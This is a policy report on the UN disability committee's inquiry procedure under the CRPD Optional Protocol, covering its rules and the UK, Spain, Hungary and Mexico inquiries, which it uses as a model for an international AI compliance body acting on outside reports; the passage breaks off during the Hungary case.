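# The disability convention's inquiry procedure as a model for an international AI compliance body that acts on outside reports

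## The treaty, its committee and the question for AI

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) is a United Nations human rights treaty. States that join it, called States parties, take on legal duties toward disabled people in areas such as education, work, health care and voting. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2006, and it came into force in May 2008. By June 2026, 192 countries and the European Union had ratified it (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for full realization of rights of persons with disabilities*, 2026), so nearly every state in the world is now a State party.

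The Assembly adopted a second, much shorter treaty, the Optional Protocol, together with the Convention. A state can join the Convention without joining the Protocol. The Protocol gives two extra powers to the committee of experts that monitors the Convention, but creates no new rights for disabled people. One of these powers is to open an inquiry, which is a confidential investigation of a state. The committee can do this when it receives reliable information of grave or systematic violations. Anyone can provide that information, including a campaign group or a private individual.

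Governments are discussing how to oversee the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Those companies, like states, know far more about their own conduct than any overseer does. Could an international body for AI start investigations based on outside reports, as the disability committee can?

### The Committee and its three tools

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Committee) has 18 members. They are independent experts who serve in their own capacity and not as government representatives, according to the International Disability Alliance, a network of disability organizations. States nominate the candidates, and the States parties elect members for four-year terms. Members can be re-elected once. States therefore choose the people who will judge them, but are not supposed to instruct those people once they are elected.

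*Towards Inclusive Equality* (2018), by Uldry and former Committee chair Theresia Degener, sorts the Committee's work by the treaty that authorizes it. Under the Convention, the Committee reviews reports from states and publishes "general comments", its interpretations of what the treaty requires. Under the Optional Protocol, it handles individual complaints and conducts inquiries. The Committee can use three of these tools, all but the general comments, to examine a particular state.

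| Tool | Who sets it going | What the Committee examines | Which states it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| State report | The state, on a fixed timetable | The state's whole record under the Convention | All States parties to the Convention |
| Individual complaint | A victim, or someone acting for one | One case | States parties to the Optional Protocol |
| Inquiry | The Committee, on information from any source | A pattern of conduct | States parties to the Optional Protocol that have not opted out of inquiries |

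The Committee's routine work is reviewing state reports. According to Refworld's *UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD)*, a state must submit its first report within two years of joining and another every four years after that. One or two Committee members act as rapporteurs for the country and lead the review, according to CGLJ's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. The Committee sends the state a "list of issues" containing written questions, and ends the review by adopting "concluding observations" with its criticisms and recommendations. Since 2013 it has also offered a shorter procedure, in which it sends the questions first and the state's answers serve as the report.

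The four-year cycle is largely theoretical. The Committee adopted concluding observations on five states at the session that closed in August 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary*. It has lately met twice a year, though when the August session ended the UN could not give dates for the next one. At two sessions a year and five states a session, one round of all 192 countries would take about 19 years. That is a rough figure from a single session, and other sessions may have covered more states, but scheduled reviews are plainly a poor way to catch a problem while it is happening.

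Complaints address a specific wrong more quickly, but the conditions for admitting them are strict. Under the *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006, Centre for International Law copy), the Committee must reject a complaint that is anonymous or that it or another international procedure has already examined. It must also reject a complaint if the person has not first tried the remedies available at home, unless those would take unreasonably long or would probably not help. If the complaint meets these conditions, the state has six months to answer in writing. The Committee then considers the complaint in closed session and sends any recommendations to the state and the person who complained.

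A complaint can be as narrow as one prison's treatment of one man, as in *Hamilton v. Jamaica* (1995), a case from a different UN body, the Human Rights Committee. *Monitoring the Convention and the Optional Protocol*, a chapter of a handbook from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, describes the case. The complainant was a prisoner on death row, paralysed in both legs, who could climb onto his bed only with extreme difficulty. The Human Rights Committee found that the prison authorities had violated his right to humane treatment by failing to take his disability into account.

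An inquiry into the same subject would examine how a country's prisons treat disabled prisoners in general, and which laws, budgets or habits produce that treatment. Nobody in Hamilton's position would need to come forward. The Protocol bars anonymous complaints and requires complainants to try national remedies first, but neither rule applies to inquiries. This matters because disabled people in locked institutions, or under the legal control of a guardian, may have no practical way to write to a committee in Geneva. UN DESA describes the inquiry as the tool for addressing systematic and widespread violations and their structural causes, and the complaint as the tool for redress in individual cases.

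States gave up less than the breadth of the inquiry power suggests. A state that joins the Optional Protocol has to accept complaints, but it may declare on joining that it does not accept inquiries. Many states have not joined the Protocol. The meeting record of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2025) lists 192 States parties to the Convention and 107 to the Protocol, which is about 56 percent. A speaker at the Committee's anniversary event in August 2026 said about two thirds, but that would require some twenty more states to have joined in the intervening seventeen months.

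### Why a monitor needs outside sources

An outside source is a person or organization other than a government that gives information to a monitoring body. Every monitoring body has reason to listen to outside sources because the party it monitors holds most of the evidence and also writes the reports. For example, a health ministry that runs psychiatric hospitals keeps the admission records, decides which statistics to collect, and drafts the passage on those hospitals in the state's report to the Committee.

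Even an honest report can describe the law accurately and miss what happens to people. In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the States parties that more than 90 percent of countries have laws guaranteeing the rights of disabled people, yet a third of disabled children experience neglect or violence. A monitor that read only statutes and official summaries would learn mostly about the laws and little about the neglect and violence.

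The Committee already uses outsiders to correct for this in its routine reviews. While preparing its questions to a state, it meets civil society groups and organizations of disabled people so that members can check what the state has told them, as the handbook *International Disability Law* explains. According to the UN Geneva record of the August 2026 event, these organizations also submit "alternative reports", which respond to the state's official one, and brief the Committee in private sessions. European Disability Forum's *The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2019), a guide for such groups, calls their knowledge of conditions in their own countries extremely valuable to the Committee. The Forum represents the groups it is praising, so its praise alone is weak evidence, but people who live in an institution, or visit it, know things about it that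 its managers may leave out.

Outsiders can comment during a routine review, but the review starts on a schedule. Under the inquiry procedure, information from an outsider can prompt the committee to start the process.

That gives outsiders real influence, which calls for care because a campaign group may see only the worst cases, have a quarrel with the government or be wrong. The Committee's guidelines offer some protection. As the International Disability Alliance summarizes them, they call on a group that requests an inquiry to identify itself, substantiate the violations it alleges and give the information on which it relies. They also invite the group to suggest others who could contribute, such as universities, human rights institutions and local organizations. These contributors may be able to corroborate the report, meaning support it with evidence that does not depend on the same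 source.

### The question for AI

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its position resembles that of the health ministry, because it runs the training, keeps the logs, carries out most of the safety tests and decides how much to publish. An outside monitor would find it harder than the Committee does to get first-hand accounts. Disabled people experience violations of the Convention directly and can describe them, whereas hardly anyone outside a developer can observe a training run or an internal test. Much of the useful information would probably have to come from whistleblowers, who are current or former insiders reporting wrongdoing or danger at the organization.

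As of early December 2026, there is no global body to which someone could report an AI company and expect an investigation. The UN has two new institutions for AI, a scientific panel and a forum for states called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* describes the panel as 40 experts who are to replace hype and fear with shared evidence. Guterres told the Security Council on November 24 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither role includes investigating companies. Older UN agencies do not fill the gap. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an advisory body, found that many of them touch on AI governance but that "none does so in a comprehensive manner".

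The European Union comes closest to being an exception. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models. But the Commission regulates one market under EU law, and does not enforce an agreement among the states where frontier AI developers work.

World leaders are still asking for something broader, which suggests that it does not yet exist. On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), which took the wording from the news agency AFP. The UN's own news service, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reports a much weaker request,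 that states "begin discussions" on such a framework. Its summary of the framework includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but does not mention who could start an investigation. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies themselves, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

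He leaves office at the end of December, so the follow-up will fall to his successor. The AFP report calls international regulation of AI little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. That seems fair for binding regulation as of late 2026. In September, American technology executives agreed with President Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety.

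The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron brokered on November 9, 2026, comes closer to the subject of outside reports. Six countries and ten companies initially signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, The Next Web). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The declaration remains open to new endorsements (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*), and the list has since grown. Two weeks after the signing, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that market access should depend on accepting the declaration's principles.

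The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed by governments and several leading developers, applies the idea of the outside source to AI. Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds and without fear of retaliation. But each government is to provide its own channels. The declaration creates no international office to receive the reports and no duty to act on them. The signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about serious incidents.

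The commitments on outside testing are also soft. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualification, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. The word "verification" seems to have been added late, since it is on the list of urgent priorities in the Dutch government's copy but not on the same list in the copy that Canada published on the day of signing.

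In this report, an AI compliance body is a hypothetical international body that would check whether states and frontier AI developers comply with an AI agreement. It would need an agreement with duties specific enough to identify a breach. Several groups have drafted such an agreement, but none is in force. The body would also have to deal with private companies, whereas the Committee deals only with governments. Powers that work on states that have consented to them may not work on companies that haven't.

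Nobody has tried the inquiry model on AI, so any conclusion about whether it would transfer is an inference from neighboring cases. The evidence on the model itself consists of the legal texts, the inquiries that the Committee has completed and published, and the record of what states did afterwards. The practice of other international bodies helps distinguish features peculiar to the disability treaty from those common to monitors that accept outside information. The evidence on AI consists of the draft agreements and the reports that whistleblowers and outside groups have already made about developers. The comparison is imperfect because the disability inquiries concern governments, whose laws and institutions change over years, while the AI evidence mostly concerns companies, which can replace their leading model within months.

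## What the legal texts require before an inquiry can start

States negotiated the Optional Protocol, and only states can change it. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote at a meeting of States parties, approval by the UN General Assembly and acceptance by two thirds of the States parties, and even then it binds only the states that accept it. Articles 6 to 8, which deal with inquiries, fill less than a page. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities set out the detailed steps in its own *Rules of procedure* (2016). Two thirds of the members present and voting can amend those rules on 24 hours' notice, or suspend any of them, provided the result is consistent with the Convention and the Protocol. A safeguard is therefore much harder to change if it is in the Protocol than if it is only in the rules.

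The Committee revised its 2016 rules in March 2024. It made the shorter reporting procedure the default, changed the provisions on individual complaints and allowed itself to adopt reports on the follow-up to inquiries, according to the *Report of the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2024). The UN library dates the new *Rules of procedure* (2024) to April 19 of that year. None of the changes that the Committee listed concerns the steps before an inquiry, but the rule numbers seem to have moved up by one. The *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2025) cites rule 76 for a duty that was in rule 75 in 2016. The *Report on the investigation into Mexico conducted pursuant to Article 6* (2026) cites rule 83 for the same type of assessment that the *Inquiry concerning Hungary under article 6 of the Optional Protocol* (2020) placed under rule 82. In the 2016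 numbering, the inquiry rules run from 78 to 91.

### From a report to an inquiry

The procedure in article 6 of the Protocol begins when the Committee receives "reliable information indicating grave or systematic violations". The rules then set out stages, some mandatory for the Committee and some optional.

| Stage (2016 rules) | Duty | Option | The state's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt (78–79) | The UN Secretary-General passes the information to the Committee and keeps a permanent record of it | The Committee compiles information of its own | No role yet |
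| Preliminary check (82) | The Committee decides whether the information is reliable and indicates grave or systematic violations | It checks the content, the source or both, and looks for further facts | No role yet |
| Invitation (83) | If satisfied, it invites the state to comment, and takes any comments into account | It gathers more from officials, organizations, experts and other individuals | May comment within a fixed time |
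| Inquiry (84–88) | It keeps the inquiry confidential and seeks the state's cooperation throughout | It appoints members to investigate and requests a visit | May refuse the visit |
| Findings (89) | It sends its findings to the state | It adds comments and recommendations | Must reply within six months |
| Follow-up (90) | None | It invites the state to describe what it has done | No fixed deadline |

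A report needs no particular form. Rule 78 covers information that "is or appears to be" meant for the inquiry procedure, so a letter that doesn't mention article 6 can still reach the Committee's members if UN staff recognize its purpose. That gives the staff some influence over what the Committee sees, particularly when they circulate only a brief summary, though any member can ask for the full information.

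Under rule 79 the Committee can also compile information on its own initiative, including from other UN bodies, so in practice an outside source can start the process but is not required. This goes a little beyond the Protocol, which applies when the Committee "receives" reliable information. A state could argue that the Committee has not received information it went looking for. The argument seems weak, since a UN agency that hands over its files is a source like any other, but the Committee is relying on a rule it wrote itself and not on express words that states agreed to.

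Rule 82 requires the Committee to decide, as a preliminary check, whether the information is reliable, but lets it choose whether to investigate the information or its source before deciding. The Committee could therefore accept a submission largely because it trusts the sender. Its *Inquiry concerning Spain carried out by the Committee under article 6* (2018) describes something close to this. After opening an inquiry into Spanish schools, the Committee received another request on the same subject from a member of Spain's official monitoring mechanism for the Convention. It added the request to the open inquiry, partly because it had already analysed the information and partly "in view of the reliability of the source".

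Once the Committee is satisfied that it has reliable information about grave violations, rule 83 obliges it to invite the state to comment. Under rule 84, the Committee "may" then appoint one or more members to conduct an inquiry, but it is never obliged to. It can stop after reading the state's comments, without giving reasons.

The person or group that sent the information has no formal standing, and the inquiry rules give them no right to see the state's reply, learn the outcome or challenge a refusal. Someone who brings an individual complaint receives the Committee's recommendations, whereas article 6 provides for the findings of an inquiry to go only to the state. The lack of standing prevents a campaign group from running the case against a government it dislikes, but it also means that a source who took a risk to send information may never officially hear whether anybody acted on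 it.

### What a state can refuse

A state consents to inquiries in general when it joins the Protocol without opting out, and the Committee does not need its consent again for a particular inquiry. Under article 8, a state can opt out only when it signs, ratifies or accedes to the Protocol. A government that wanted to opt out after learning of the Committee's interest would have to leave the Protocol, and under article 16 its departure would take effect only a year after the UN received notice. A state that opted out can later withdraw its declaration under rule 91, and the inquiry rules then apply to it.

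Article 6 permits a visit only "where warranted and with the consent of the State Party", and rule 86 requires the Committee to request that consent. A refusal does not end the inquiry, since the members choose their own methods and can collect documents and testimony elsewhere. But they would lose the chance to walk through an institution and talk to the people living in it. If the best evidence is inside, the state can keep the Committee from seeing it. The Protocol has no penalty for refusing a visit, and relies on the Committee's duty to seek cooperation "at all stages".

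The Protocol gives the Committee no means of enforcing its recommendations. A state must submit observations on the findings within six months, but it can use them to reject every finding. After that, article 7 allows the Committee to invite the state to report on what it has done. The 2024 amendment on follow-up reports lets the Committee state publicly that a government has done too little, but gives it no new power to compel the government to act.

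Publicity is probably the strongest pressure the Committee has, yet neither articles 6 to 8 nor the inquiry rules expressly provide for publishing an inquiry report. Rule 80 keeps inquiry documents confidential, with an exception for compliance with article 7. In the Spanish and Hungarian cases, the Committee itself decided that its report would become public after the state's six months had run out. It posted the Mexico report together with the government's observations, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session* (2026). Anyone copying the procedure from the legal texts alone could easily leave out publication.

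### Either grave or systematic

Article 6 refers to "grave or systematic violations", so a violation of either kind is enough. People often misquote this. The House of Commons Library's *The UN Inquiry into the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a briefing for British members of parliament, misquotes the phrase as "grave and systematic violations". It also refers to "reliable evidence" where the Protocol has "reliable information". Both changes make the requirements for an inquiry sound stricter than they are.

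The Protocol requires "grave or systematic" violations, but groups that want an inquiry tend to allege both, which may be why the test is sometimes misread as requiring both. The association that wrote to the Committee about Spain alleged grave and systematic violations, and so did the source in the Hungarian case. When the Committee decided to investigate Hungary, it used the Protocol's wording, "grave or systematic".

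Whether violations must be both grave and systematic, or only one of the two, could determine whether an outside source can start an inquiry. If a fire killed dozens of residents in one neglected care home, a group with evidence about that home might be able to show grave violations but not a national pattern. Another group might have a copy of a discriminatory regulation, which is good evidence of a pattern, but no medical records or testimony to show how badly it harms people. If the Protocol required both, neither group's evidence would be enough by itself.

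The Protocol does not define "grave" or "systematic". The Committee defined them in its inquiry reports, citing earlier inquiries by the UN committees on women's and children's rights. In the Hungary report, it considered violations grave if they were likely to cause victims substantial harm, leading to further segregation, isolation or impoverishment. To judge this, it looks at the scale, prevalence, nature and impact of the violations. Likely harm is enough, so the Committee does not have to prove that each victim was injured.

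Scale and prevalence, however, measure how widespread something is, so the Committee's definition of "grave" includes some of what one would expect under "systematic". The fire in a single care home would be harder to fit under that definition than under the ordinary meaning of the word, though it could still qualify on nature and impact. The Committee has not explained how it would weigh a terrible event that happened only once.

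In the same report, "systematic" refers to the organized nature of the acts and the improbability that they occurred at random. Laws, policies and practices meet this test if they disproportionately harm disabled people, whether by intent or in effect. The Committee's footnote cites its Spain report and paragraph 113 of its report on the United Kingdom. In the Spain report, the Committee wrote that a state can deny equal rights systematically on purpose, or through discriminatory laws or policies "with or without such intent".

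This makes an outsider's task much easier. Proving what ministers intended would usually require internal papers or a witness from the ministry, but the effects of a law can show up in the statute itself, in official statistics and in what happens to people. Much of the documentary evidence in the Spanish inquiry was already public.

The Committee has not always specified whether a state's violations were grave, systematic or both. For Spain, it concluded only that the findings indicated "grave or systematic violations". For the United Kingdom, it clarified only afterwards that the violations were both, according to the journalist John Pring's *UN confirms that UK government's treaty violations were both grave AND systematic* (June 2017). The campaign group Disabled People Against Cuts responded that the government's actions were "obviously based on a deliberate intention to cause harm".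 The word "systematic" does not imply such intent, since the Committee's definition also covers unintended harm. The Committee used "grave and systematic" again in its 2024 follow-up on the United Kingdom, which Disability Rights UK's *UN Committee slams government failure to address disability rights violations* (2024) quotes.

In the Hungary report, the Committee made separate findings on "grave" and "systematic", and added that the violations of disabled children's rights were both. It took the same approach in the Mexico report. The unofficial English translation of that report uses "serious" instead of "grave", as does the English version of the Committee's public statement, *Independent living and community inclusion, access to justice, and reparations for people* (OHCHR, 2026). The different word does not seem to lower the standard, because the definition is almost the same as the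 one in the Hungary report, which the Committee cites.

The Committee found violations that were both grave and systematic in Hungary, Mexico and, according to its later statement, the United Kingdom. It left open whether those in Spain were both. None of the four cases clearly rests on only one of the two criteria. The "or" in "grave or systematic" probably matters most at the start, when a source may have only part of the evidence and the Committee can look for the rest in an investigation.

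### A standard of reliability that nobody has defined

Neither the Protocol nor the inquiry rules defines "reliable". Article 6 also sets a modest standard for the information, which only has to indicate violations, not prove them.

The Committee judges reliability before the state can comment, and again when it draws its conclusions. In the Spanish case, its working group on communications and inquiries found one association's information reliable before the Committee sent it to the government. In its conclusions, the Committee also called the findings of the whole inquiry "reliable", but by then it had interviewed more than 165 people and collected many documents. The Hungary report begins with the statement that the Committee "received reliable information", which does not explain how the Committee reached that view.

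"Reliable" seems to mean sound enough to justify the next step. This is sensible because some steps burden the state far more than others. An invitation to comment takes up some officials' time, while a published finding of grave violations can damage a government's reputation for years and should rest on much more evidence.

A government could fairly object that this leaves too much to the Committee's discretion. The same 18-member body decides whether a report is credible, appoints investigators from among its members and adopts the final conclusions. Neither the Protocol nor the rules provide for an appeal. Because the meetings are closed, the Committee could act on a report about one country and ignore a similar report about another without the public knowing.

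One remedy would be a fixed rule of evidence, requiring for example official documents, sworn first-hand testimony or two independent witnesses. Such a rule could fail, as the Mexico report shows. The Committee found that people living in institutions could complain only through complaint boxes, which they rarely used, and that their complaints led to no investigations. Civil society groups often could not get into institutions, or could not interview residents without staff listening. The national human rights commission censored its own findings because it feared reprisals.

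Under those conditions, requiring documents or official confirmation would give the institutions under suspicion a large say in whether an inquiry could begin. A former resident with a true account but no documents would fail the test, and so might a small local organization that had heard the same story from many families but could not enter the institution to check it. An open standard lets the Committee take such accounts seriously and look for corroboration afterwards, since it has more power to do so than the people reporting.

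The reply argues convincingly against a fixed rule, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. The Committee could publish the factors it weighs when judging reliability, or briefly tell a source why it declined to act, without excluding anyone. It could add both steps to its rules by a two-thirds vote of its members. Keeping the decision secret is a separate problem from leaving the standard open, and the difficulty of getting evidence out of institutions does not justify the secrecy.

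Wrongly accepting a false report at the first stage also does less damage than the objection implies. The state can comment before the Committee appoints anyone, supply information during the inquiry and answer the findings. It might face months of work, and embarrassment if the matter leaked, but the Committee cannot go straight from the report to a finding. If the Committee wrongly dismisses a true report, however, the rules give the source no way to ask it to reconsider, although nothing prevents the source from writing again with more evidence.

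### Anonymous sources

Article 2 of the Protocol bars anonymous complaints, but it covers only "communications", the Protocol's term for individual complaints. Article 6 refers instead to "information" and lists no grounds for rejection, so it also omits the bar on events that ended before the Protocol took effect for the state. The omission is probably deliberate, since the two articles are so close together in a short treaty. It also makes sense, because the Committee has to know who a person is to consider what a state owes them, while a pattern of abuse exists regardless of who reports it.

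Anonymous information is legally admissible, but it has to be better than information from a source the Committee knows. Rule 82 allows the Committee to check the reliability of "the information and/or the sources", and with an anonymous report it can check only the information. The report would therefore need details that someone else could confirm, such as the name of an institution, the date of a death or a line in a budget. The Committee's guidelines also call on groups requesting an inquiry to identify themselves.

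Many sources will worry more about the government learning their name than about the Committee knowing it. Article 6 requires the Committee to invite the state to comment on the information, and in the Spanish case the Committee sent the state what it had received. The inquiry rules do not specify whether the Committee should remove names first, and they have no equivalent of Rule 76, which lets it withhold the names of complainants and victims from its decisions on individual complaints.

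The Committee's practice on naming its sources varies. Its Hungary report does not name the source, while its Spain report identifies the association SOLCOM in a footnote. The OHCHR statement on Mexico names the campaign group Disability Rights International as a source of information that the Committee examined in depth. An established organization may welcome being named, but an employee of a psychiatric hospital probably would not, and the inquiry rules do not guarantee that the Committee would leave the employee's name out of its report, as it did for the source in Hungary.

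Witnesses who testify in person give up more of their anonymity. Under rule 87, anyone who testifies before the investigating members must make a solemn declaration about the truth of their testimony and the confidentiality of the procedure. In Spain, everyone the Committee contacted and invited to its meetings and hearings signed one. An anonymous person can therefore help start an inquiry but would find it hard to testify in it without giving the Committee their name.

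### Protection from reprisal

The Protocol has no article protecting people from reprisal for giving information to the Committee. The only protection in the inquiry rules is one paragraph, rule 87(4), which requires the Committee to inform the state that it must take all appropriate steps to prevent ill-treatment or intimidation of individuals under its jurisdiction who take part in hearings or meet the investigating members.

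This covers a witness during a visit but does not expressly cover the person who sent the first report, perhaps a year or more earlier, even though there might be no visit without that report. The rule also has a weak legal basis, since states never negotiated it and the Committee cannot create new treaty obligations for them by amending its own procedures. The Committee's only duty under the rule is to inform the state. There is no procedure for reporting a reprisal and no stated consequence for one. Rule 87(2) also gives the state a part in setting the "conditions and guarantees" for hearings. This may be unavoidable on the state's own territory, but it is awkward when the witness is afraid of that state.

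The disability committee could have gone further on protection. The rules of another UN treaty body, the Committee on Enforced Disappearances (2012), list a separate rule headed "Protection measures" after the rules on visits. The disability committee's 2016 rules have no rule with such a heading, and protection is not among the changes it reported in 2024.

Besides the self-censorship at Mexico's human rights commission, the Committee recorded that some civil society groups had been warned of legal action if they kept supporting people who wanted to leave institutions. Those warnings concerned the groups' ordinary work, not their contact with the UN, but they show the kind of pressure a source may face. Rule 87(4) would offer a whistleblower in a private company even less protection, because it is addressed to the state and doesn't mention dismissal or lawsuits, the obvious threats from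 an employer.

These provisions set out what the Committee may do, but how it uses them is much harder to study. Rule 78 gives the Committee's members access to the permanent record of incoming information, and no inquiry rule gives access to anyone else. In its report on the March 2024 session, the Committee disclosed only that it had "considered matters related to inquiry proceedings", apart from its work on follow-up. Outsiders cannot tell from such entries how many reports arrived, how many the Committee judged unreliable or how many it never took up. The inquiries it completed and published are the main evidence of how the rules work in practice.

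## How outside reports became findings in the published inquiries

The Committee has published reports on four inquiries: the United Kingdom (2016), Spain (2018), Hungary (2020) and Mexico (2026). The Mexico report appears to be the only new one since 2020. In each case, the Committee investigated information from an outside organization, sent members to visit with the government's consent, and found grave or systematic violations.

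The inquiries dealt with welfare cuts, special schools, guardianship and residential institutions. Governments mostly act openly in these areas, under published laws and with public money, so the Committee often had to decide whether facts already available amounted to what the outside organization alleged, and seldom had to uncover a secret.

### The United Kingdom: checking facts the government disputed

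In April 2013, organizations of disabled people asked the Committee to investigate changes to Britain's welfare system, which they said were harming disabled people. The Committee opened an inquiry about a year later. Two members visited London, Manchester, Birmingham, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast in October 2015 (BBC News, 2016). The BBC wrongly dated the start of the investigation to 2012, before the request arrived. The inquiry drew on more than 200 interviews and more than 3,000 pages of documents.

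According to the House of Commons Library, British newspapers revealed the confidential inquiry at the end of August 2015. The government still allowed the committee members to visit some weeks later.

The organizations and the government disagreed about some of the facts. The Committee explained in its report that it had compared the disputed claims with official statistics, parliamentary inquiry reports, and documents that public bodies had released under freedom-of-information law.

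Suppose a group alleges that assessors wrongly judge sick people fit for work, and the ministry replies that its assessments are accurate. Tribunal statistics would show how often judges overturn the decisions. A parliamentary inquiry may have questioned the ministry's officials and the company that employs the assessors. A freedom-of-information release may include an internal review of the assessments. If these all support the allegation, the Committee can accept it without choosing between the group's word and the ministry's.

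These sources vary in strength. A government can hardly dismiss its own statistics, but they cover only what officials decided to count. They might show how many people lost a payment but not how those people then paid for food or care. Freedom-of-information releases also come from the government, but an outsider usually has to know what to ask for. Parliamentary inquiries have the advantage of hearing from both sides, but their witnesses include campaign groups that may also give evidence to the Committee. If a group tells both the same story and the Committee cites the parliamentary report, the story still has only one source.

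Some of the most damaging evidence came from the government itself, which had assessed several of the reforms before introducing them and predicted that disabled people would suffer. The Committee listed this among the reasons for its conclusion. It also criticized the government for never assessing the reforms together. A disabled person might lose some housing benefit, have a disability payment cut and receive fewer hours of care at home, but each assessment covered only one of those changes. The government had maintained that nobody could reliably calculate the combined effect, but the Committee replied that reliable sources considered it feasible.

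The Committee found violations of the rights to independent living, to work, and to an adequate standard of living and social protection, according to the Scottish Human Rights Commission's summary. The organizations that requested the inquiry helped bring about these findings without needing a leaked document, largely, it seems, by connecting published facts that officials had treated separately and by putting the Committee in touch with people who could describe the effects.

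### Spain: a true statistic that misled

In September 2014 SOLCOM, a Spanish association for the social inclusion of disabled people, alleged that Spain's education system was excluding disabled students from ordinary schools. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities sent two members to six Spanish cities in January and February 2017. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 165 people, including officials from the central government and all 17 regional governments, judges, lawyers and academics. They also heard from parents.

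In its defense, the Spanish government told the Committee that 99.6 percent of pupils attended mainstream schools and 0.4 percent attended special schools. The Committee did not dispute these figures, but objected that they obscured what was happening to disabled pupils. It put the share of disabled people affected by segregation at around 20 percent.

Both figures could be correct, because the government counted all pupils and the Committee counted only disabled ones. If 2 percent of pupils are disabled and a fifth of those attend special schools, then 0.4 percent of all pupils attend special schools and 99.6 percent do not. An outside organization that knows the field can spot this at once, but an official in Geneva reading the government's submission might take the 99.6 percent as proof that the allegation was wrong.

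Another weakness of the government's figure was that it counted a child as being in a mainstream school even if the child spent most of the week in a separate classroom there. During their visit, the Committee's members saw such children, as well as disabled pupils in ordinary classrooms doing work that had little to do with the lesson. At one school, staff kept removing the tactile markings from a blind or partially sighted student's desk and chair to clean them, a problem that national enrollment statistics would not show.

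The Committee could establish most of the legal side of its case from published texts. Spanish education law allowed special schools where ordinary ones could not meet a pupil's needs. The Committee traced this wording back to a 1982 law. Parents who disagreed with a placement could go to court, but a final ruling could take three years or more, and the child had to attend the assigned school in the meantime. Parents who kept their child at home risked prosecution for neglect, and the Committee heard from some who had been prosecuted.

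The other public evidence included government data and the annual reports of Spain's official monitoring mechanism for the Convention. The Committee also received some confidential documents but did not attribute any particular finding to them.

The Spanish Committee of Representatives of Persons with Disabilities (CERMI) is part of the official monitoring mechanism, and it also sent the Committee the second request for an inquiry, in May 2016. So when the Committee relied on the mechanism's annual reports, it was partly relying on an organization that had asked it to investigate. CERMI may well have been right, and its official role gave it better access than most campaign groups have. But the mechanism's reports corroborate CERMI's request less strongly than an unconnected source would.

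One of the Committee's own figures also needed more explanation. It cited statistics for Catalonia in which 88 percent of disabled pupils "reportedly" spent all their time in a special school and only 2 percent spent all of it in a mainstream one. This is hard to reconcile with a national figure of around 20 percent. Catalonia might be an extreme case, or the statistics might cover only pupils with greater needs, but the Committee gave no reference that would show which explanation is right. The finding of segregation doesn't depend on this figure, because the law and the government's own description of the system show that special schools exist and that officials can send children to them against their parents' wishes.

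### Hungary: official figures and visits to the houses

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities received the request about Hungary on June 14, 2017. The committee did not name the sender, but the Validity Foundation, a legal advocacy group based in Budapest, says it made the request. The sender alleged that Hungary was depriving large numbers of disabled people of the right to make their own decisions by placing them under guardianship. It also alleged that the government was spending public money, some of it from the European Union, on moving people from large institutions into smaller ones.

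Two members visited for twelve days in January and February 2019. The inquiry produced more than 200 interviews and about 2,300 pages of information. The Committee also asked the EU for information, which was a sensible way to seek corroboration because the EU had paid for much of the building and is itself a party to the Convention. The Committee did not describe the EU's answer in its report, though it planned to send the EU a copy.

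The findings on guardianship rested mainly on official statistics. Hungary had reformed its law in 2013 so that judges could restrict a person's decisions in only some areas of life, such as money or health care. In 2017, 24,212 people were under this partial guardianship, but for 14,745 of them, about 61 percent, the restriction covered every area. The reform had also created an alternative in which a supporter helps a person decide, but only 167 people were using it in 2017, compared with roughly 55,000 under guardianship. Anyone with access to the figures could see that the new law had changed little in practice.

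The Committee handled some of the figures badly, however. It found that the number of disabled people under guardianship had grown by 14 percent since 2008, but the same report gave totals of 54,656 for 2008 and 55,056 for 2017, an increase of less than 1 percent. Another passage gave 61,563 for 2013 and 54,959 for the end of 2018, a fall of about 11 percent. The Committee complained that Hungary's data were inconsistent and even contradictory, which may explain the error, but it should have noticed that its own numbers did not support its finding. The error doesn't vindicate Hungary, because the Committee objected to guardianship itself, and tens of thousands of people were still under it. But it shows why a state needs a chance to check the findings in detail before they become public.

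Numbers were much less useful for judging the small homes. In 2011, Hungary began moving people out of institutions with more than 50 residents. It moved 655 people in the first phase and planned to move 10,000 more between 2017 and 2036. These figures look like progress, and Hungarian law describes the new "supported housing" as accommodation with support for independent living.

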